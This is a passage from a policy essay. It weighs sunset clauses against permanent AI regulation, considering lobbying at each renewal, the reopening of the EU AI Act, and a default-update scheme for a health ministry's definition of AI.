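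Lobbying is a more serious objection. Rebecca Kysar, another law professor, argued in *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) that temporary tax provisions give companies a reason to lobby before each expiry and give politicians repeated chances to ask them for contributions. With AI rules, the largest developers could afford to take part in every renewal, but most patients and tenants could not.

Making a rule permanent doesn't prevent lobbying. The AI Act has no general expiry date, and companies still persuaded the EU to reopen it before most of its duties applied. The advantage of permanence is that opponents must win a vote to weaken the law, and even then they may get only part of what they want. For example, the Commission proposed to stop requiring companies to register systems they had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. After civil society groups objected, the final law kept a simpler form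 of registration.

The American evidence also concerns agencies, surveillance powers and tax breaks, and in each case officials or companies had a strong interest in renewal. It is a weak guide to how often legislators would renew a rule that powerful companies wanted to end. It also doesn't measure whether renewal makes definitions more accurate, since a legislature can extend a law by changing only the date.

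Legislators could get some of the pressure of a sunset clause without the risk of a lapse by making updates the default. The health ministry could publish a revised definition of AI every two years, which would take effect after three months unless the legislature voted against it. Hospitals would then get an updated definition even if the legislature was too busy to act. The EU's delegated acts already work this way, though not for the definition of an AI system. However, this would give the ministry considerable power over who must obey the law, and companies would lobby it instead of the legislature. The legislature could limit that power by letting the ministry add kinds of software to the definition but not remove them.
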